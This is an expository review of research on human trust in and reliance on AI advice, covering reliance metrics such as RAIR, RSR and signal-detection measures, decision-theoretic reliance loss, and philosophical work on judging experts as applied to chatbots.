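# Discerning users and trust in AI systems: models and evidence on checking, transparency and reliance

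## Trust, reliance and discernment: what the words mean and how they are measured

Researchers in psychology, economics, philosophy and human-computer interaction study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems are often right but sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers can look much like their right ones, so users have to decide when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to do without it. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to 1997 work on automation by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who used the terms "misuse" and "disuse".

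A person in Europe with a fever and a headache suspects influenza and enters the symptoms into an online screening tool. The tool returns "dengue", a tropical disease that people very rarely catch in Europe. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a similar tool, whose results are discussed below. Four different things are involved when the person decides what to believe.

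Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the tool without checking it. It is an attitude towards the tool as a whole, and the person may hold it before using the tool. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the tool deserves that trust, whatever anyone thinks of it. A tool trained mostly on dengue patients deserves less. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects an answer. Discernment is the ability to tell which answers are probably right and which are probably wrong. Someone who rejects everything a computer produces would also get the dengue case right, but without using discernment.

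Researchers also distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts right output and rejects wrong output, case by case. A user may know that a tool is right four times in five but still rely on it inappropriately because they can't tell which answers are wrong.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and a person can have either without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best option available. A customer may also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Some of this is explained by checking cost, which is the time, effort or money needed to find out whether an answer is sound.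 A person with no time to look anything up may rely on a tool without trusting it much. Some game-theoretic models leave out attitude and define trust as checking less often.

### Judging the answer and judging the provider

The person with the fever can check the answer itself, by asking whether the symptoms fit and how common dengue is in the area. They can also check the people behind the tool, by asking who built it, what data they used, whether they profit from frightening people, and whether a competent regulator oversees them. A doctor might be good at checking the answer but know nothing about the company, while the reverse might be true of a journalist who covers the industry. Trust that depends on either kind of evidence, such as a regulator's record or the system's past behaviour, is conditional trust.

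Questionnaires tend to mix trust in a system's performance with trust in its character. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces a typical set of twelve statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Some are about performance ("The system is reliable"), some are about character ("The system has integrity"), and one covers both ("I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs"). A low score could come from someone who caught the tool in an error or from someone who dislikes the company.

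Other measures look only at behaviour. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to an AI. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI then decided how many to give back. Participants knew that it aimed to maximise its own points. The number sent is a fair measure of willingness to be vulnerable to another party, but it does not show whether a participant could spot a wrong diagnosis, because the game contains no answer to check.

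### The standard experiment

Most experiments on discernment examine how people respond to an AI's answer. The usual design comes from older research on how people take advice from other people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Schemmer and colleagues used this sequence to score reliance. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They keep the four in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both.

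| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) spells out the counting rules:

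- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of cases of correct AI reliance, divided by all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of cases of correct self-reliance, divided by all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

A perfect user scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never switches scores 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR. On a two-choice task, if a person switches at random in a fixed share of cases, the two ratios add up to 1, whatever that share is. Neither ratio means much alone, but a sum above 1 is evidence of discernment.

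The symptom experiment shows how much this matters. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people in the United Kingdom diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with advice. Each participant used two tools. One came from balanced data and the other from data heavy with dengue cases, and the experimenters chose the examples so that both were right exactly half the time. With the dengue-heavy tool, average RSR was 0.75, against 0.58 with the balanced one. Taken alone, that looks as if people resisted bad advice better when the tool was biased. But RAIR fell from 0.55 to 0.12. People had mostly stopped listening, to good advice as well as bad. The sums are 0.87 for the biased tool and 1.13 for the balanced one. (With three diseases to choose from, the random benchmark of 1 is only approximate, since a person can also switch to the third option.)

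Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start are excluded because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI. If the person thinks "influenza", the tool returns "influenza" and the final answer is "influenza", the record looks the same whether the person deferred to the tool, weighed its answer carefully or never looked at the screen. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases where someone abandons an answer that the AI has confirmed, because that is hard to describe as relying on anyone. They add an ethical reason for recording the first answer. A doctor who gave up a correct cancer diagnosis because of the AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the cancer anyway.

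Because of this exclusion, the two ratios miss any mistake that a person and an AI share. Agreement may itself do harm, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion examine its reasoning less closely. The design is also somewhat artificial. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real decisions people see the AI's recommendation before forming a view, and that a person who has committed to a first answer may cling to it.

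Researchers also differ in what they count. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses the label "correct AI reliance" for every acceptance of right advice, including cases where the user already had the right answer. Reliance will usually look much healthier by this measure, because it credits users for agreeing with what they already believed.

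### Accuracy can rise without discernment

Many studies skip the ratios and report only how often the final decision was right, which can mislead. For example, an AI might be right 75% of the time on a task with two possible answers. Because there are only two answers, rejecting wrong advice always yields the right one. The final score is therefore the share of cases in which the user follows right advice plus the share in which the user rejects wrong advice. This identity is the core of the framework by Schoeffer and colleagues.

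Ana follows 90% of the AI's advice, chosen at random. In every 100 recommendations, she follows 67.5 of the 75 right ones and rejects 2.5 of the 25 wrong ones, so she scores 70%. Ben follows 60%, also at random, and scores 55% (45 plus 10). Chloe follows 90% of the right advice but only 50% of the wrong advice, and scores 80% (67.5 plus 12.5). Only Chloe scores higher than the AI alone, which scores 75%.

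Suppose a company redesigns its screen and every user like Ben starts behaving like Ana. Accuracy rises by 15 points because people follow the AI's advice more often, but they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. The gain therefore doesn't show that the new design helps people use AI wisely. Users like Ana and Ben would do best to let the AI answer everything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect in real data. Explanations slightly raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

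Conversely, the same amount of reliance can go with very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows two-thirds of its advice. The team scores 100% if the user rejects only the wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if the user rejects only correct ones.

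The same calculation also shows how discerning a user must be for human oversight to improve accuracy. An AI that is right 75% of the time gives three times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so a user improves on it only if she is more than three times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Chloe is five times as likely, which is enough here, but with an AI that is right 95% of the time she would need to be more than nineteen times as likely. A user who improves the results of a mediocre system can therefore worsen those of a good one, even if she is as discerning as before.

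Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures a user's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general readiness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to cases where the person and the AI disagree, counting accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after both are converted to a normal-distribution scale. It is zero for anyone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion, written c, measures general readiness to accept advice and is lower for users who accept it more readily. If the rates in the example also hold for cases of disagreement, the three users have the following values.

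| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 70% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 55% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Chloe | 90% | 50% | 80% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Ana and Ben differ only in c, and d′ picks out Chloe.

The right criterion depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, gives a formula for when a checker should correct a statement. The checker should act once the evidence is more likely to appear with an error than with a true statement by a certain factor. That factor is the ratio of true statements to errors, multiplied by the stakes in leaving a true statement alone and divided by the stakes in catching an error. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the stakes are equal, the factor is 3, the same three-to-one as before. If catching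 an error matters three times as much, it drops to 1. Accepting answers as readily as is sensible for film recommendations can therefore be much too lenient for medicines, even if the two systems are equally accurate and the user is equally good at spotting errors in both.

### Separating too much reliance from poor discernment

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in how the field talks about reliance. Ana is an example. She scores below the AI and would do better if she followed it more often, so she seems to rely on it too little. Yet of her 30 mistakes in every hundred cases, 22.5 come from accepting wrong advice and only 7.5 from rejecting right advice, so by a count of errors she relies on it too much.

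One problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance is that it depends on how a decision turned out. Passi and colleagues quote an example from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time, and unsure today, consults an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible, but under an outcome-based definition it is inappropriate if this happens to be the one case in 100,000 that the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, meaning whether the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right.

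Guo and colleagues make that idea measurable by defining the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. Their benchmark is the score of an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right in every kind of case, and who always makes the better choice. This is the highest score anyone could achieve using the pair. The baseline is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining human and machine can add.

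Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases of a two-choice task. In 60 familiar cases the AI has a 90% chance of being right, and in 40 unusual ones it has a 20% chance. Always following the AI gets 62 right on average, and always following the person gets 38, so the baseline is 62. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in the familiar cases and the person in the unusual ones, and gets 86 right on average (54 plus 32), so the most that can be gained over the baseline is 24 correct answers.

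A real participant follows the AI 70 times, in 50 of the familiar cases and 20 of the unusual ones, and scores 66, which is 20 points below the rational decision-maker's 86. To explain the gap, Guo and colleagues calculate what the rational decision-maker would score if it also had to follow the AI 70 times. It would do so in all 60 familiar cases and the 10 least bad of the others, and would score 80. The drop from 86 to 80 is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The drop from 80 to 66 is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. This participant does rely on the AI too much, but advice to rely on it less would recover at most 6 points, because the other 14 depend on telling the cases apart.

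Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and found much the same imbalance in one of the best known, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. That study gave people an AI's help with multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test, and suggested that explanations made participants rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human's opinion, which made the experiment poorly suited to studying good teamwork. In Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting re-arrest,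 people who gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The benchmark is demanding because no real user knows the odds for each kind of case. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues also set it too high by estimating those odds from the same data they were scoring, though a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions. The method requires the person's own answer for every case and a choice between two recommendations. It also doesn't show whether someone with a large discrimination loss misjudges the AI or themselves. Still, it separates two problems that need different remedies.

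### What studies measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed how researchers measure reliance on AI in 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results and mostly from 2023 to 2025. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

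Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only trust, agreement or accuracy, so the wider literature is presumably less careful than the studies they included.

Even careful papers use the same word to mean different things. About half use what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer. On this view, a person who starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and stays wrong has over-relied on the AI. The scheme of Schemmer and colleagues does not count this case at all. Papers also calculate rates with different denominators. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 40 times, the person is initially right in 10 of those cases, and the person switches to the AI's wrong answer in 5 of those 10. The review's formula divides by all disagreements, which gives an over-reliance rate of 12.5%. Dividing only by the cases in which over-reliance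 was possible gives 50%. It is therefore risky to compare rates across papers without reading their methods.

The settings are also narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, seven used a simulated AI, and most examined single encounters, so trust had no chance to build or collapse over weeks.

Trust questionnaires remain popular alongside behavioural measures, but their scores are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence tended to score lower on the questionnaire, while those who used the AI's explanations tended to score higher.

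The gap between trust and reliance has several causes. People give one overall rating of a system on a questionnaire, but they decide whether to rely on it answer by answer. Schoeffer and colleagues add time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence, which change what people do without changing what they think of the system. Convenience also contributes. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They rated the experts higher on knowledge, but social barriers kept them from asking.

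The questionnaires are still useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests of competent AI use, reports that scores on both a twelve-item trust scale and a three-item short form change when experimenters make a system more or less trustworthy, as a study of calibrated trust requires. But a score alone does not show good judgement, because either high or low trust may be right for a given system.

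Behavioural measures are also harder to apply to chatbots. The scoring above assumes a single piece of advice that is wholly right or wholly wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe how conversation breaks that assumption. A user may talk with a chatbot for an hour, keep its outline, drop two of its claims and reword the rest. A chatbot may also argue for both of two options, and if the user accepts its argument but rejects its recommendation, it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. An older measure, weight of advice, allows for degrees of reliance, but only when the answers are numbers. For example, someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has moved half the distance towards the advice.

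Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacement measures. Researchers could compare a user's draft with the final text to see how much of the AI's wording survived, or follow the AI's influence turn by turn. They could also plant errors and record whether users check. For questions with no right answer, such as career advice, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting it as over-reliance if a person relied on the AI and did not get the outcome they wanted. This last proposal faces the difficulty that Fok and Weld raised, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Planted errors look more promising, since the experimenter knows where they are and can count both the errors a user catches and the sound passages they needlessly change.

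### Kinds of transparency

Transparency, in this field, means information that users receive about a system or about one of its outputs. It comes in several forms:

- Accuracy figures tell users how often the system was right on test cases.
- Audits and regulators' findings report what outsiders learned when they examined the system or the company behind it.
- Confidence displays show how likely a particular answer is to be right, with a percentage, a coloured highlight or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but".
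- Explanations give reasons for an answer, for instance by marking the words in a hotel review that counted most towards the verdict "fake".
- Critiques and two-sided explanations set out the case against an answer, sometimes next to the case for it.
- Sources and background facts give users something outside the answer to check it against; if a chatbot offers Johnny Cash as a Canadian singer, a note that Cash was American settles the matter.

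Accuracy figures and audits most directly affect calibrated trust, because they are the same for every answer, but they may also help discernment. In the hotel-review data, Guo and colleagues found a smaller discrimination loss among people who saw the AI's accuracy than among people who saw a heatmap of important words, possibly because users who know how often the AI is right can compare that with their own confidence in each case and defer to it only when unsure.

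Designers can also try to change how people decide without giving them new information. Cognitive forcing means using interface features that make users think before they see or accept the AI's answer, such as a screen that first asks for their own diagnosis.

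## How a person can judge a source that knows more than they do

An experimenter must know the correct answer to score a response as right or wrong, but a person with a fever doesn't know it and often can't find out before deciding what to do. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Modern philosophers have mostly discussed the problem in relation to human experts, but many of their arguments are also relevant to machines.

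### Why it can be rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he could not gather the evidence for relativity. He could perhaps do so for any one of his other beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for example that the expert has done the necessary research. These reasons are not evidence for the claim and do not strengthen the case for it.

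Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who spent about 50 person-years collecting data and far more on equipment and analysis. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If knowing something requires having all the evidence for it yourself, nobody knows what that paper established.

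Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a layperson who works everything out alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Laypeople can raise objections, but only experts can judge whether the objections are any good. However, he allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such personal objections matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly.

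He also points out that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. This is hard to verify with a chatbot. If it accurately summarises a medical guideline, the chain runs through the guideline to the clinical trials behind it. But a plausible sentence it made up, with no such chain behind it, may look identical to the user.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

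Hardwig called the layperson's reliance blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks this goes too far, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of their own worth relying on. A general rule that people may believe what others tell them doesn't help, since the novice can't believe both. Goldman examines five kinds of evidence that might help the novice decide which expert to believe.

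A novice can first look at the arguments that the experts offer. Much of an expert's argument is "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't tell whether its premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But if one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice draws a conclusion about the speaker and only then about the subject. Style can easily mislead the novice, since well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts.

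The novice could also count how many other experts take each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this fails. Suppose X believes a claim H. The strength of X's belief as evidence is a ratio: the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If Y believes H too, the novice should multiply that ratio by a second one:

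P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

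For example, a novice may have no leaning on a yes-or-no question before hearing from an expert who is right 80% of the time. The odds that the expert's answer is right are 4 to 1 (0.8 divided by 0.2), so the novice should be 80% confident in it. If a second expert who is equally accurate and fully independent agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and confidence to 94%. Agreement from a thousand disciples who repeat whatever the first expert says would leave confidence at 80%.

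Y can be partly independent of X either by reaching the belief without X, for example through a separate experiment, or by examining X's reasons critically before accepting them. Goldman thinks novices can often presume that scientists have some of this independence. When experts are split, though, a small independent group may outweigh a large dependent one, so a novice can learn little from the count alone. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even a follower who never questions a guru can clearly provide evidence of the guru's reliability if that follower is good at judging experts and chose this guru over a dozen others. In Goldman's terms, the novice has then learned something about X's reliability that the first ratio did not include. But this is a reason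 to count people who are good at judging experts, and most crowds of followers are not made up of such people.

A person can also judge a source by its credentials and by ratings from other experts. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree vouch that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. Credentials and ratings therefore offer little protection if the whole field is mistaken. The nearest equivalent for AI is an audit or a regulator's approval, and a user who relies on one has to judge the auditor or regulator instead.

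Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might arise because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. Evidence of bias doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole discipline shares a bias, for example because everyone in it benefits from overstating its findings.

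Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can use them even in subjects they don't know, because a statement can be hard for them to check at one time and easy at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can see that the car now runs. Luck is unlikely to explain an expert's success when there are many possible answers, such as the tens of thousands of medicines a doctor might prescribe. Once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

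However, people can't check many sources' track records. A juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. Some answers can never be checked, and others can be checked only when it's too late to be useful. Even a patient's recovery doesn't prove the treatment worked, because the patient might have got better without it. Goldman's test is whether treated cases recover faster than untreated ones, and a single patient can't make that comparison.

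### How vigilant people are

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people do much of this weighing without being taught, using mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. Speakers may use true or false information to influence their listeners, so communication would not stay worthwhile for listeners who believed everything. Some of the mechanisms assess whether the speaker is competent and means well. Others assess the content. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, and a conflict with them prompts a closer look. For example, if you think that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt one or the other.

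Content vigilance, which means checking a claim against what one already believes, requires relevant beliefs, so it is weakest on the subjects where people most need an expert. For example, a person diagnosed with dengue in Europe will be surprised if they know it is a tropical disease, but someone who has never heard of dengue has nothing to compare the diagnosis with.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argue that people automatically accept what they are told and examine it afterwards, if at all. In one experiment, participants read invented definitions such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, participants later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to put effort into these statements, because nothing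 followed from their being false. They cite a 2005 experiment by Uri Hasson and colleagues that used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. They add that people who become critical only when circumstances call for it must already be watching the circumstances. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still pay some attention to where everyone is going.

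The reply weakens Gilbert's evidence, but people can be vigilant without being good at telling whom to trust. Sperber and colleagues report that people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did (a correlation of 0.73). This shows that people look for signs of trustworthiness quickly, but not that they read them correctly. People are also poor at detecting lies from behaviour, even after training and even when the liars are three years old.

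Sperber and colleagues accept that vigilance works less well beyond face-to-face conversation. People rarely ask whether everyone repeating a claim got it from the same source, and they often accept a reputation simply because it is widespread. Sperber and colleagues consider it reasonable, up to a point, to rely on Google's rankings without understanding them, because people adopted the search engine after seeing that it worked and can still judge the pages it lists. A chatbot that gives a single answer without sources leaves users less to judge.

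### Well-placed trust and the limits of disclosure

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected two ideas common in public debate, that low trust is the problem and that more openness is the cure. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she counters the first idea with the example of people who plainly trusted too much when they handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she says. This is close to what AI researchers now call calibrated trust.

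O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that deception, rather than secrecy, undermines trust. Friends and doctors earn trust without disclosing everything, and publishing more does not by itself make people more honest. It can make them less honest, since people who know that the public will read their reports may write blandly or distort the truth. Too much information also confuses readers who can't sort it. Disclosure helps when people can trace a particular claim to its source and check that source in a way that doesn't just repeat it, as reading a second copy of the same newspaper would.

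The same disclosure can be useful to one person and useless to another. In their definition of transparency for algorithmic tools, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen require information to be understandable and relevant as well as available and accessible, and they hold that transparency is always of something, for some audience and for some purpose. A company might publish that its symptom checker was right for 92% of test patients. A person with a fever would learn little from this figure unless they could find out whether those patients were like them, though a medical statistician might learn a lot from the full test report.

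O'Neill proposes what she calls intelligent accountability, in which institutions answer to independent examiners with the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. The public must then decide whether to trust the examiners. O'Neill accepts this, arguing that people need trust because no guarantee is complete.

### Trust as no longer asking

O'Neill recommends active inquiry. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust in which a person has stopped inquiring and is generally disposed not to question something. A climber who trusts a rope doesn't think about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it, because they test each step. This kind of trust comes in degrees, and a person can keep it despite an occasional doubt. It can also result from careful thought, and people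 with limited time and attention couldn't manage without it.

Many philosophers, following Annette Baier, hold that people can rely on objects but can trust only other people, because only people can betray them. Nguyen replies that climbers speak of trusting ropes, and that earthquake survivors describe something like betrayal by the ground. He explains that trust lets an outside thing work as part of oneself, so its failure feels like the failure of one's own memory or hands. Sanford Goldberg argues instead that a person who feels let down by a phone is really blaming its makers. Nguyen answers that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work, and that a climber who wonders about an old rope is asking what has happened to it since it left the factory.

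O'Neill's and Nguyen's accounts are compatible if a person inquires first and trusts afterwards. The danger is that once people stop questioning a source, they have no occasion to notice that it no longer deserves their trust. A user may keep relying on a tool after it has changed, or may trust it just as readily on questions they never tested it on.

### When explaining to the public damages expert work

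Nguyen also develops O'Neill's remarks on openness in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), which gives two arguments against requiring experts to justify their decisions to the public. The first is that outsiders often can't follow an expert's real reasons, so experts who must satisfy them will either invent reasons for public use or restrict themselves to decisions that are easy to defend. The second is that some reasons, which Nguyen calls intimate reasons, depend on a community's shared experience and are hard to explain to people without it. Members who must explain themselves to everyone come under pressure to give up the understanding that this experience gave them.

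People who use AI tools could face a similar pressure. If a hospital requires doctors to explain in writing each time they overrule a diagnostic system, a doctor with a sound but hard-to-explain suspicion may go along with the system because that is easier to defend.

One reply is that secrecy protects bad experts as well as good ones. Nguyen agrees that transparency roots out corruption, and concludes that society needs both transparency and trust but can only reach painful compromises between them. A second reply is that the arguments apply much more to some kinds of disclosure than to others. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* distinguishes forms of transparency by audience and purpose, and focuses on scientists' values and interests. A scientist can disclose who paid for a study without putting expert reasoning into lay terms, and Goldman's cancer-drug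 example suggests that laypeople can use this information. Publishing how often an expert was right also leaves the expert free to reason in any way that works. But disclosing interests also has risks, and the same article lists unwarranted scepticism and a false sense of trust among the dangers of transparency.

Philosophers who write about algorithms also worry about who controls the explanation. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines governments' use of machine learning to make decisions about citizens. One popular remedy is the counterfactual explanation, which tells people what change, such as a higher income, would have led to a different result. Pamuk argues that this remedy and general transparency are meant to empower individuals but create problematic forms of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. She proposes explanations designed to help the public scrutinise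 those in power. *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) raises the possibility that algorithmic transparency can itself manipulate people. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) shares the concern but defines manipulation differently. On the "vulnerability view", manipulators exploit a weakness in their target. Klenk prefers the "indifference view", on which they want an effect and don't care whether their method shows the target good reasons. By this standard, a company that chose whichever explanation kept the most customers would be manipulating them, even if the explanation was true.

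### Whether fluent reasons are evidence

A user can sometimes directly check the reasons a chatbot gives for an answer. If the chatbot supplies a short calculation, or a quotation from a page the user can open, the user can judge the argument on its merits, and the chatbot's reliability hardly matters.

Users often can't check a source's reasons and are impressed by how good they sound. This is Goldman's indirect justification, and it depends on an inference about what best explains the performance. When a person answers hard medical questions quickly and in detail, the best explanation is usually years of study, because few people could do it otherwise. A language model learns to write by predicting and imitating text, so it can sound the same without having the knowledge. Fluency is evidence of a right answer only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. If a model is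 equally fluent in both cases, its fluency doesn't help users tell which answers are right. Developers who train models on people's ratings also risk creating the kind of market for demeanour that Brewer warned about.

Goldman's other sign of ignorance is an objection left unanswered. This sign is also less useful with a chatbot, which can produce some reply to almost any objection. The user would have to judge whether the reply was any good, which is what novices find hardest.

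### Whether agreement between models is independent

A cautious user might ask a second chatbot the same question. By Goldman's test, its agreement is evidence only to the extent that it would have disagreed if the first had been wrong. Models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web pages, including the same mistakes. A developer may also train one model on the output of another, which comes close to Goldman's case of the guru and the disciple. Asking the same model twice is an even weaker check, though it may reveal answers that vary by chance.

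This kind of dependence varies in degree. Suppose the first model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the second agrees with 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Agreement then raises a user's confidence from 80% to 86%, compared with the 94% that full independence would justify. Agreement is stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because two independent models are unlikely to make the same mistake. If both name the same obscure court case, either the case is real or the models share a source of error.

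Users can make a second opinion more independent by changing how the system reaches it, for example by having one model recall a figure and another compute it from the raw data. Even if the two answers are not fully independent, when they contradict each other, a person who knows nothing about the subject can tell that at least one is wrong.

### Whether a track record carries over

People often use a source's record on one task to judge how well it will do on a related one. A doctor who has treated one illness well will probably be competent with a related one, and Goldman's definition of expertise includes the ability to answer new questions in a field. The inference works because people have long experience of which human abilities tend to occur together. An AI system may have a different pattern of abilities, so its success on one task is weaker evidence about a related one.

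A system's record in one place may not predict its accuracy in another, even if the task and the system stay the same. Suppose a symptom checker returns "dengue" for 95% of patients who have dengue and for 5% of feverish patients who don't. In a tropical clinic where half the feverish patients have dengue, its "dengue" verdicts are right 95% of the time. In a European town where one feverish patient in a thousand has it, they are right about 2% of the time, because false alarms far outnumber real cases. A user in the town who judged the tool by its record at the clinic would be badly misled.

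Personal experience is also limited because users build their record of a system from answers they could check, but want help with answers they can't. They also count any error they missed as a success. The record may be out of date too, since a company can change a model without changing its name. As with Nguyen's old rope, the maker's reputation doesn't establish the current condition of the product.

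### Which claims need experiments

Goldman's proof of when a second source's agreement adds no evidence doesn't depend on experiments, and neither does the point that contradictory answers can't both be right. But to learn how much a second chatbot's agreement should count, researchers have to measure how often models make the same mistakes. They also have to measure whether models give more convincing reasons for right answers than for wrong ones.

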